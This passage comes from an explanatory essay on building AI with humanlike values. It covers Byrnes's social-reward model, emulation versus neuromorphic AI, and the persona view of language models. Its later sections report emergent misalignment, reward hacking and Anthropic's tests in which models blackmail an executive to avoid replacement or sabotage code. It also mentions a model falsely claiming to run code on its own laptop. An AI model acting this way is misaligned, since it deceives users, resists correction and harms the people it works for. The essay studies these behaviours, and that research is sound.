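Jilk and colleagues also doubt that engineers could choose a neuromorphic machine's goals independently of its intelligence. Children have basic drives, such as curiosity and the wish for company, before they have any concepts, and these drives shape what they learn. An infant with no interest in voices, for instance, would probably struggle to learn a language. A machine might therefore need social drives to become intelligent. If engineers chose drives towards caring, belonging and cooperation, the machine could also learn to treat people well. Jilk and colleagues would make the machine's rewards fade once a drive was satisfied, just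 as food becomes less rewarding after a meal, so that it wouldn't pursue anything without limit.

However, not all social drives are kind. A wish for company might help a child learn to speak, but so might a wish to impress or dominate other children. One of the paper's co-authors has since decided that its approach is inadequate even for a fairly humanlike AGI. He thinks the machine probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He also points out that people behave well partly because of the society around them, and a machine wouldn't be in the same position. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* notes that people already have many of the traits that worry AI researchers, including strong goals, deceptiveness and unpredictability.

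In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, David Jilk went further. He wants to copy the human design throughout and bring the machine up like a child in a caring home. He calls this a "devil you know" strategy because we know a lot about how children develop and almost nothing about how an alien mind would. He sees an advantage in a machine whose motives don't reduce to a single purpose, because we call a person who pursues one goal without mercy a sociopath.

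Jilk accepts that we couldn't know such a machine's goals in advance, any more than parents can know what their children will want as adults. He also expects it to take some control over human behaviour and institutions. He largely gives up on specifying goals, since the designers would be hoping for good goals rather than choosing them.

### Byrnes's model of human motivation

A reader of Jilk's essay asked why the machine would respond to its upbringing like a well-behaved child. Steven Byrnes replied that researchers should find out how human social instincts work in enough detail to write them into source code, a problem he has worked on for years.

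Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he uses the name "Learning Subsystem" for the more than 90 per cent of the brain that, in his view, learns from scratch. This includes the cortex, where most conscious thought takes place. The rest is the "Steering Subsystem", mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks the genome largely hardcodes. They work together as follows:

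1. The Learning Subsystem builds a model of the world and uses it to come up with possible plans.
2. The Steering Subsystem gives innate rewards and penalties. Eating when hungry is good, for example, and pain is bad.
3. The Learning Subsystem learns which thoughts and plans tend to lead to reward, so those plans become appealing.
4. The person acts on an appealing plan, and what happens next improves both the model and the predictions of reward.

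A programmer would recognise this as a form of reinforcement learning. The code for a brain-like AGI would include a reward function, which programmers could write however they liked. Byrnes thinks this would be their most important choice. Without suitable social rewards, he expects the machine to be highly capable and indifferent to people. *Two paths forward*, another part of his series, rejects the idea that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough, since a machine without such rewards would have no reason to care about affection and would learn little from it.

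In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four social rewards that he thinks people have:

| | If I see the other person as a friend | If I see the other person as an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| When I think about how they feel | Sympathy Reward: I enjoy their pleasure and dislike their pain | Schadenfreude Reward: I enjoy their pain |
| When they are thinking about me | Approval Reward: I enjoy being liked and admired | Provocation Reward: I enjoy picking a fight |

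He would leave out the rewards for enemies, perhaps by making the machine treat everyone as a friend. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But people seem to understand each other's feelings partly by briefly sharing them, so he worries that a machine incapable of spite might not recognise it in others. He may therefore need to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

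Sympathy Reward alone would have the same flaw as the proposal Hibbard withdrew, because the machine could make people happy by drugging them against their will. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. People who want their friends to think well of them eventually take pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what others want, even when nobody is watching.

Byrnes argues that the right strength for Sympathy Reward must lie somewhere between so weak that it has no effect and so strong that it overrides everything else. A simple example shows why that setting might be hard to find. Suppose the machine gives each option a total of

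*w* × pleasure + pride

where *w* is the strength of Sympathy Reward. Drugging everyone scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for pride, while leaving people free scores 6 and 8. With *w* set to 1, freedom wins by 14 to 10. Then the machine invents a drug that scores 100 for pleasure. Drugging people now wins by 100 to 14, although nobody has changed its motives. To keep freedom ahead, *w* would have to be below about 0.09. A setting that is safe for a weak machine might be unsafe for a stronger one, unless pride could veto an option.

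To build Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, engineers would need to give the machine concepts of human emotions, connect them to the code that issues rewards, and make sure the machine used them whenever it thought about people. The machine could practice Sympathy Reward with videos, but Approval Reward would require live conversation, because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine. Engineers could also choose whose approval the machine wanted.

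### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes describes several ways his approach could fail. The machine might care about too few beings and treat people as we treat bacteria, or it might care about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

A machine that wants approval could also learn from each approval that seeming honest works, whether or not it was honest. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine tends to admire people who know about wine, and then to take pride in becoming one of them. Similarly, a machine that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth. Byrnes thinks he became so scrupulous about honesty this way himself, and he admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

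Engineers must also decide when to stop teaching the machine. If they keep labelling its actions as good or bad, new technology will eventually create situations in which their labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, they face de Blanc's problem of goals that lose their meaning as the machine's understanding changes. Byrnes has no solution, but he notes that human societies already face much the same problem.

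His favourite plan is to build an AGI that wants to work out the truth about the dangers of advanced AI and share it with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of looks worse.

Some parts of the model have more support than others. Neuroscientists broadly agree that brains learn from rewards and that the hypothalamus is involved in basic drives. The circuits for sympathy and approval are Byrnes's own hypothesis, and nobody has tested whether a machine that had them would become kind. But his account is more useful to engineers than the general advice to copy human upbringing, because it specifies what they would have to discover and build.

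### Do humanlike concepts help?

Any plan for teaching human values is easier if the machine groups things much as its teachers do. Suppose a machine knows that people give "returned a neighbour's lost dog" 9 out of 10 and "stole a neighbour's dog" 1. It then meets "took a neighbour's dog to the vet while she was ill". A simple way to guess the new score is to average the known scores, weighted by how similar each action is to the new one:

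predicted score = Σ (similarity × known score) / Σ similarity

If the machine represents the action as people do, it might assign a similarity of 0.9 to the returned dog and 0.1 to the stolen dog, and predict 8.2. If it gives more weight to the fact that someone took a dog from its owner, it might assign 0.2 and 0.8 instead, and predict 2.6.

Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). They asked people to rate written descriptions of actions, and collected judgements of the actions' similarity from people and several language models. Simple learning programs then used these judgements to choose actions, with people's ratings as their reward. Programs that used more humanlike similarity judgements made fewer bad choices while learning, and were better at judging actions they hadn't tried.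 The results held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

This is direct evidence that humanlike concepts can speed up the learning of values, at least in a small and simple setting. But people may judge fraud and theft to be similar partly because they think both are wrong. If so, the programs that used people's similarity judgments already had some information about the values they were supposed to learn.

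In a larger 2025 study in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used an odd-one-out test in which people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well. They trained a "teacher" model on about 4.7 million human choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object. They then used the teacher to generate millions of new choices about other pictures, and retrained several leading vision models on these.

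To check the result, they collected new judgements from 473 people. On questions about broad categories, the original models' answers matched people's between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After retraining, they matched between 66 and 69 per cent of the time. People agreed with each other about 62 per cent of the time, but a model can exceed that by learning to give the most common answer. The retrained models were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

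The researchers made these models more humanlike by changing their training, without making their architecture more brain-like. Engineers may therefore not need to copy the brain to give a machine humanlike concepts.

Humanlike concepts may not be essential either. In 2023 Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found that those that represented images very much as people do learned well from few examples, but so did those that represented them very differently. Models in between did worst. The study tested the learning of visual categories, so it leaves open whether very unhuman concepts would work as well for learning values.

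### Understanding values and wanting them

In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the programs pursued human values because the researchers rewarded them for it. The concepts contribute little to the goal, as reversing the rewards in the dog example shows. If the returned dog now scores 1 and the stolen dog 9, the machine with humanlike similarities predicts 1.8 for the trip to the vet, as far below the midpoint of 5 as 8.2 was above it. The same similarities would make it equally good at finding the actions people hate most.

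People can also understand values without caring about them. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders and found that their judgements were much like other people's. The offenders seemed to understand the difference between right and wrong but not to care about it.

Humanlike concepts still help with goal specification in two ways. First, when designers describe a goal, the machine is more likely to understand what they mean, including in cases they never mentioned. Second, designers can give the machine the right reward only if it represents what they want to reward, which is why Byrnes's approach requires it to have concepts of human emotions. But the motivation to pursue the goal has to come from somewhere else, such as a reward function.

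### When human learning goes wrong

Human values sometimes fail to develop even in a good home. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose frontal brain regions were damaged before 16 months of age. Both grew up in stable families with well-educated parents, and their siblings developed normally. Both scored in the normal range on most tests of intellect, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. They also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, unlike most people who suffer similar damage as adults, who still know the rules.

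Two cases can't show how often this happens, and the damage affected more than a single drive. But they show that a mostly human brain and a caring upbringing may not be enough to learn human values. If the engineers of a humanlike machine left out the wrong part, ordinary intelligence tests might not reveal the omission.

Byrnes suspects that much of human personality comes from innate drives that are stronger in some people than in others. He wants to compare this theory with the large literature on personality to find out which drive strengths produce adults who care about truth and respect other people's wishes. Engineers could then learn from a range of real people instead of a single average human.

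Power can change even people with ordinary brains. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had volunteers act as leaders who decided how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose to increase their own earnings at the expense of the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to abuse their position. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but this didn't protect them from the effects of power. As in other experiments on power, the stakes were small.

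Byrnes presents the question of whether power would corrupt a machine too as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that Approval Reward works among equals, who can catch and shame each other. A machine that never expected to get caught might have no reason to be honest, and one that wanted admiration could brainwash people into giving it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". That example is disputed because Lee's government detained opponents without trial.

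Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive great differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. The leadership experiments fit the second half of that conclusion, since honesty alone didn't protect those leaders. Engineers would therefore need to know what kind of pride or conscience would.

### Competition from less humanlike machines

A humanlike machine with good values could still lose to rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that a close copy of the brain would be hard to modify and upgrade, and that some advantages over people would be easier to achieve with a very unhuman architecture. Developers would then have a reason to build less humanlike machines, whether or not these were safe, and a safe design would not help much if few people used it.

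This objection is strongest against proposals like Waser's, which try to copy as much of the human design as possible. It is weaker against Byrnes's plan, which assumes that someone has already worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built a powerful AGI on the same principles. A kind version and a ruthless one could then use the same learning system and differ mainly in their rewards, so the kind one might be only slightly less capable. But the ruthless version could still lie, steal and break agreements whenever that helped it win. Byrnes expects that other groups could build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and perhaps within months, so even a successful design would have little time to make the world safer before a ruthless rival appeared.

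## Is a partial copy of the brain riskier than a full copy or none?

The brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes would be neuromorphic AI, which several writers consider the most dangerous of the three routes to AGI.

*Neuromorphic AI*, an Alignment Forum entry by Alex_Altair and plex, compares neuromorphic AI, which partly copies the brain, with whole brain emulation and AI designed from scratch. A whole brain emulation reproduces human values closely, and a design from scratch may be clean enough for good theoretical guarantees. Neuromorphic AI has neither advantage, and its creators may understand what they copy only well enough to simulate it.

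Eth (2017) writes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI last for similar reasons in his book *Superintelligence*. An emulation may be even messier inside, but it has safeguards such as compassion if the original person had them.

If this is right, making a machine more brain-like raises the risk at first and lowers it only as the machine approaches a full copy. The ranking is disputed. Jilk and colleagues deny that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than other kinds, and Sotala and Yampolskiy name humanlike architectures as one of the two most promising long-term approaches.

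### Why the risk might peak in the middle

Eth plots expected safety against likeness to the brain and gets a J-shaped curve, which combines two effects. Brain-like machines are messier and harder to align with chosen values, so safety falls as likeness rises. But machines very close to a brain also contain human values, which raises safety steeply at the end. Eth drew the curve from these arguments, not from data. A simple formula shows how much its shape depends on when the human values arrive:

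safety = ½ × (1 − L) + L^n

- L is likeness to a brain, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect copy.
- The first term stands for guarantees, which fade as the design gets messier.
- The second stands for inherited human values. The larger n is, the later they arrive.

| Likeness | Safety if values arrive gradually (n = 1) | Safety if values arrive late (n = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
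| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the safety benefits of copying the brain arrive gradually, every step towards a full copy makes the machine safer, but if they arrive late, even a 90 per cent copy is slightly less safe than a machine that doesn't resemble the brain at all.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect safe emulation to arrive late. Many separate features of the brain probably keep people humane, and an emulation that lacked one of them might not be safe to run. If an emulation needs eight such features, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 43 per cent. But nobody knows how many such features there are, or how badly a mind goes wrong without one.

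### Emulation first, or de novo AI first?

Eth considers emulation the safest route. An emulation would start with roughly human intelligence, and none of the billions of people with that level of intelligence has taken over the world. Its messy architecture would also make it hard to improve quickly.

Eth reads Bostrom as leaning towards de novo AI. On this argument, de novo AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's design doesn't constrain it, so people will have to survive its arrival sooner or later. Building emulations first would add a second dangerous transition.

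Suppose people have a chance *e* of getting safely through the arrival of emulations. Their chance of then getting through the arrival of de novo AI is *d*₁ with emulations to help them and *d*₀ without. Emulation first is better if

*e* × *d*₁ > *d*₀

If *e* is 0.9 and *d*₀ is 0.5, the emulations would have to raise the second chance above 0.56. Eth thinks they could, because society might choose unusually able and ethical people to scan, and the emulations could think much faster than we do. But Eth also discusses *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson predicts a fiercely competitive economy of emulated workers. Firms there might treat safeguards as optional.

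### Would an emulated person keep their values?

An emulation could start to drift because of small errors in how its neurons change over hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, distinguishes these errors from errors in how neurons respond from moment to moment. Momentary responses seem robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The rules governing the slower changes seem more delicate. Antidepressants, for instance, alter how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think.

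An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore start as the right person and gradually become someone else. Eth expects the brain to tolerate small mistakes and suggests that psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Screening would help with faults that show immediately, but a short interview wouldn't reveal a slow change. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones*, asks what people could do with a bad first batch.

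The faster an emulation runs, the less time outsiders have to notice a change in its values. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through about 19 years in a week and 1,000 years in a year. We have no evidence about how living that long would affect anyone's values.

Copying can change the values of a population even if no individual's values change. Suppose 99 emulations put their friends first and one puts work first. If employers copy only the work-first emulation, doubling its numbers every month, its copies will outnumber the rest 128 to 99 after seven months. Anna Salamon warned about this sort of competition in her 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She also thought that the copies of one person might cooperate well enough to take over.

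Operators could prevent drift by saving an emulation and restarting it from the saved copy whenever it changed. The same technique would let a government or employer keep its emulated workers permanently in their most obedient state.

Editing emulated brains is probably the greatest threat. Salamon said that brains can become inhuman fast once people start to edit them. Eth replies that emulations would avoid changes that turned them into people they didn't want to be. They can do that only if they can foresee what a change will do, and even mild psychiatric drugs affect personality in ways patients don't expect.

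### Safer and riskier versions of the other routes

The ranking puts de novo AI above neuromorphic AI because de novo AI might come with guarantees. No one has such a guarantee for a general system, and today's leading models have no separate, readable goal to prove anything about. If we lower the ½ in the formula to 0.1, safety in the late-arrival case is 0.10 at no likeness to the brain, 0.05 at half likeness and 0.13 at three-quarters. Safety still dips at half likeness, but a fairly close partial copy is now slightly safer than no copy.

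The formula also treats likeness as a single quantity, although two machines could copy the same share of the brain but different parts of it. One might copy only the cortex's method of learning. Another might add Byrnes's proposed circuits for sympathy and approval, which would give it a reason to care about people.

The second machine would probably be safer, but developers are less likely to build it by accident. The two adults with early frontal damage had normal intelligence but little remorse, which suggests that a partial copy could become useful before it became humane. A developer who wanted a capable product might then see no reason to copy the rest. Copying every social circuit could be worse than copying none, because people's social instincts include spite.

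### How promoting emulation could backfire

If a full copy is the safest machine and a partial copy the riskiest, paying for emulation research could produce the wrong one. The argument has five steps:

1. Emulation requires better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience.
2. The same advances help people build neuromorphic AI.
3. Researchers will be able to reproduce parts of the brain's workings long before they can reproduce a whole person.
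4. AI developers will use these partial results to build something powerful.
5. What they build will be more dangerous than the AI they would otherwise have built, or will arrive sooner.

Salamon made the first two points in her talk, and they are hard to dispute. She still thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first.

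The third step is also plausible. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach, record and understand than others, so progress will be uneven. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that researchers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the unknown parts until the whole works. Finding parts that work is much easier than finding parts that work like a human's, so a project could shift from emulation to neuromorphic AI without anyone intending it.

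One commenter dissented in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion, arguing that getting from simulated neurons to neuromorphic AI should be about as hard as getting from transistors to any other AI. Another answered that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, and that the brain shows how to connect them.

The fourth step is the most uncertain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has worked out so far. It also says that a company called Flourish has $500 million and wants to discover the brain's core algorithm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Both could be right, since research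 with a small average effect can occasionally produce a breakthrough.

The fifth step relies partly on the ranking, but people who doubt the ranking may still object to anything that makes AGI arrive sooner. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI* that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. A 2011 workshop nevertheless advised against speeding up emulation technology, chiefly because it might hasten superintelligence, even though its participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if de novo AI came first. When a reader in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the same reasoning counted against speeding up de novo AI, the reply was that it did, and that Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter had also recommended against speeding up de novo AI.

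Some kinds of brain research might avoid the problem. Eth favours tiny probes that could record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. An emulation probably needs that much detail, while a neuromorphic design may need only general principles. Mapping the brain's wiring may also be fairly safe, because a map doesn't show how the brain learns.

### How much of a brain can researchers copy?

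*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field. The neuron counts below come from its web edition, *Research Report* (2025). Most of the other entries come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, whose author used Anthropic's Claude for many of the calculations.

| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | Most advanced simulation |
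|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Yes, for nearly 40 years | Basic movement, but no learning |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Yes, since 2024 | Promising results for some circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | No | Cortex, with almost 10 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | No | 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of natural speed |

The fruit fly's brain is the largest in the table with a complete map, which includes about 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 1/440 of a mouse's brain, with some 500 million synapses.

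Brain simulations are much larger than brain maps. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses, which researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, the simulation can't be an exact copy of any particular mouse's cortex. The simulation of 86 billion neurons likewise matches a human brain only in size.

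The roundworm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. The diagram doesn't specify how each connection changes with experience, and the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same connection for hours. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In a passage quoted in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Zanichelli and colleagues say that recording individual cells across the human brain will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons. Anyone emulating a person would then have to infer much of how the brain works from animals and use machine learning to fill those gaps.

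Mapping a brain cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be $86 billion for a human brain. Checking the maps has been a large part of the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 to $21 billion. AI can take over much of the proofreading, so progress in de novo AI also brings emulation closer.

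### Which route is likely to come first?

De novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, while fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on emulation. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It expects emulation to take roughly another year or more even with an AGI's help, because laboratory neurons need months to mature and researchers would have to practise on mice first.

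The timing of neuromorphic AI is harder to predict. It requires less detail about the brain than emulation does, so it will probably come earlier, and a single discovery about how the brain learns could make it arrive much sooner. But language models have advanced without copying the brain, and developers might simply add such a discovery to them.

This order undermines the plan of using emulated researchers to make de novo AI safe, since they would arrive too late. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech workshop 2023* (2023) listed having enough time before AGI as one condition for speeding up emulation to improve safety. The first emulations would also be slow and expensive. The LessWrong memo estimates that each would need about 20,000 leading AI chips, cost 40,000 dollars an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. Salamon had imagined a project with a four-year lead using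 emulations at 1,000 times human speed, which would give them 4,000 years to work on safety. At the speed the memo estimates, the same lead would give them about 20 years at most.

Emulations could still matter if governments halted AI development long enough to build them. The memo gives about a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to such a halt and that emulations prove useful during it.

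## What do language models trained on human writing show?

The developers of today's language models chose an architecture that suited their hardware and trained it to imitate human writing. The resulting models resemble people in many ways that nobody designed. They fit neither side's picture of a future AI, because their developers neither copied the brain nor wrote a goal that engineers could read.

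### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict what comes next in documents from a vast collection of text. To predict well, it has to learn whatever the text depends on. For example, it can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some method of multiplication.

Much human writing depends on what people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. One of Anthropic's models completed the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To produce this ending, a network needs to represent in some form that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it.

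After pre-training, the network can imitate a physicist, a teenager or a villain. Developers can already get a rough assistant from it by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", because a helpful reply is a likely continuation. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues did this by putting 14 sample conversations before each request.

In post-training, developers adjust the network so that the Assistant's replies suit them better. They give it good replies to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced high-scoring replies. The scores may come from people, another model or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

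### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character, or "persona", that the network could already simulate. On this view, the user is talking to something like a character in a story, and the character's traits largely determine what the system does. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

Training on human writing explains some behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an opening line of private reasoning about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal for rogue AI in stories. Developers train other humanlike behaviour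 directly. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

Studies of the networks' internal activity also give the hypothesis some support. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple detector could identify emotional content in a network's activity as accurately before post-training as after. Christina Lu and colleagues found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This pattern was already present before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

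But the Assistant has a special status among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models cannot recognise when they are producing a text themselves until they have been post-trained. The Assistant's preferences also affect text that isn't its own. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one example, the model completed the user's sentence 88 per cent of the time with the result that led to the task it liked, and 1 per cent of the time with the other result. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

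Unhuman mistakes, such as models treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9, are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a chemist who gets chemistry wrong. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because any unhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal.

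A system might also behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025 and lies about the Olympics. Or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user. An engineer who checked only the characters' honesty would miss the problem, just as testing only the moral module would miss the fault in the car-selling machine. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from outside its persona.

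### From insecure code to malice

Some of the best evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the Assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

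Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give the responses in the training examples. One way to make that precise is to treat each example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(c | x, y) = P(c) × P(y | x, c) / Σ P(c′) × P(y | x, c′), summed over every character c′

- x is the user's request, and y is the response in the training example.
- P(c) is the probability, before the example, that the Assistant is character c.
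- P(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would respond that way.
- P(c | x, y) is the probability after the example.

Suppose the network can portray only a careful helper and a saboteur, and starts out strongly favouring the helper. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After | Chance of adding a flaw on request | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
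| Careful helper | 98% | 1% | 49% | 90% | 98% |
| Saboteur | 2% | 50% | 51% | 90% | 2% |

A single unrequested flaw makes the saboteur slightly more likely than the helper. A flaw the user asked for does not change their relative likelihood, because both characters would supply it. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it but did not become broadly misaligned.

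Real training isn't literally a calculation like this. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the theory is somewhat too strong, because post-training creates some new internal features. In one study, fewer than 1 per cent of the features were new.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a more direct link between misalignment and characters in text. One pattern of activity became stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. In ordinary documents, the same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its behaviour.

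The effect is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies considerably from one question to another. They could partly predict this variation from the network's activity before the narrow training. This fits the view that the network already had the material for a bad character.

The results are also less consistent when models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models to try to reproduce Anthropic's experiment on cheating. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models reliably learned to cheat but became broadly misaligned only in some cases.

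One mistaken lesson can change much more than the behaviour it was about, which is a danger for goal specification. A security flaw doesn't itself imply a wish to rule humanity. The connection most likely comes from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be malicious in other ways too.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Ordinary commercial models have also behaved badly in tests without the harmful training that emergent misalignment requires. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own deliberately chooses a harmful action. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company and discovers that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

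Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The study tested 16 models, and those from every major developer sometimes took harmful actions.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, so blackmail doesn't prove that a model has a human wish to survive. The researchers therefore also threatened models with replacement by a system that would pursue the same goal. Most models still used blackmail at least some of the time. This looks more like a survival motive, although a model could also have learned the behavior from stories in which machines fight back when threatened.

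Critics object that the scenario is contrived. Lynch and colleagues noted that it puts the crucial facts close together, which may prompt a model to use them. The scenario also leaves few harmless ways to avoid replacement. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They criticised the AI research for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking proper controls and too readily describing models in terms of human motives.

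The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it knew nothing was at stake, although its statement that the situation was real might have been part of the role. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such case in real use at the time, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

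Anthropic's later work supports part of the criticism. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with no practice at using tools such as email. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it therefore relied on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

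This behavior can do harm even if it is role-play. The Next Web (2026) argues that a system that plays an evil AI is not far from being one. If the system controls a real email account, the executive receives the same threat whether the cause is a lasting motive or a dramatic script. The cause does affect the remedy, because developers may be able to replace a script with better examples.

The Next Web also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. For the earliest of these models, the score is weak evidence of better motives, because Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new experiments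 in which leading models failed in other ways, by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Describing a goal as a character

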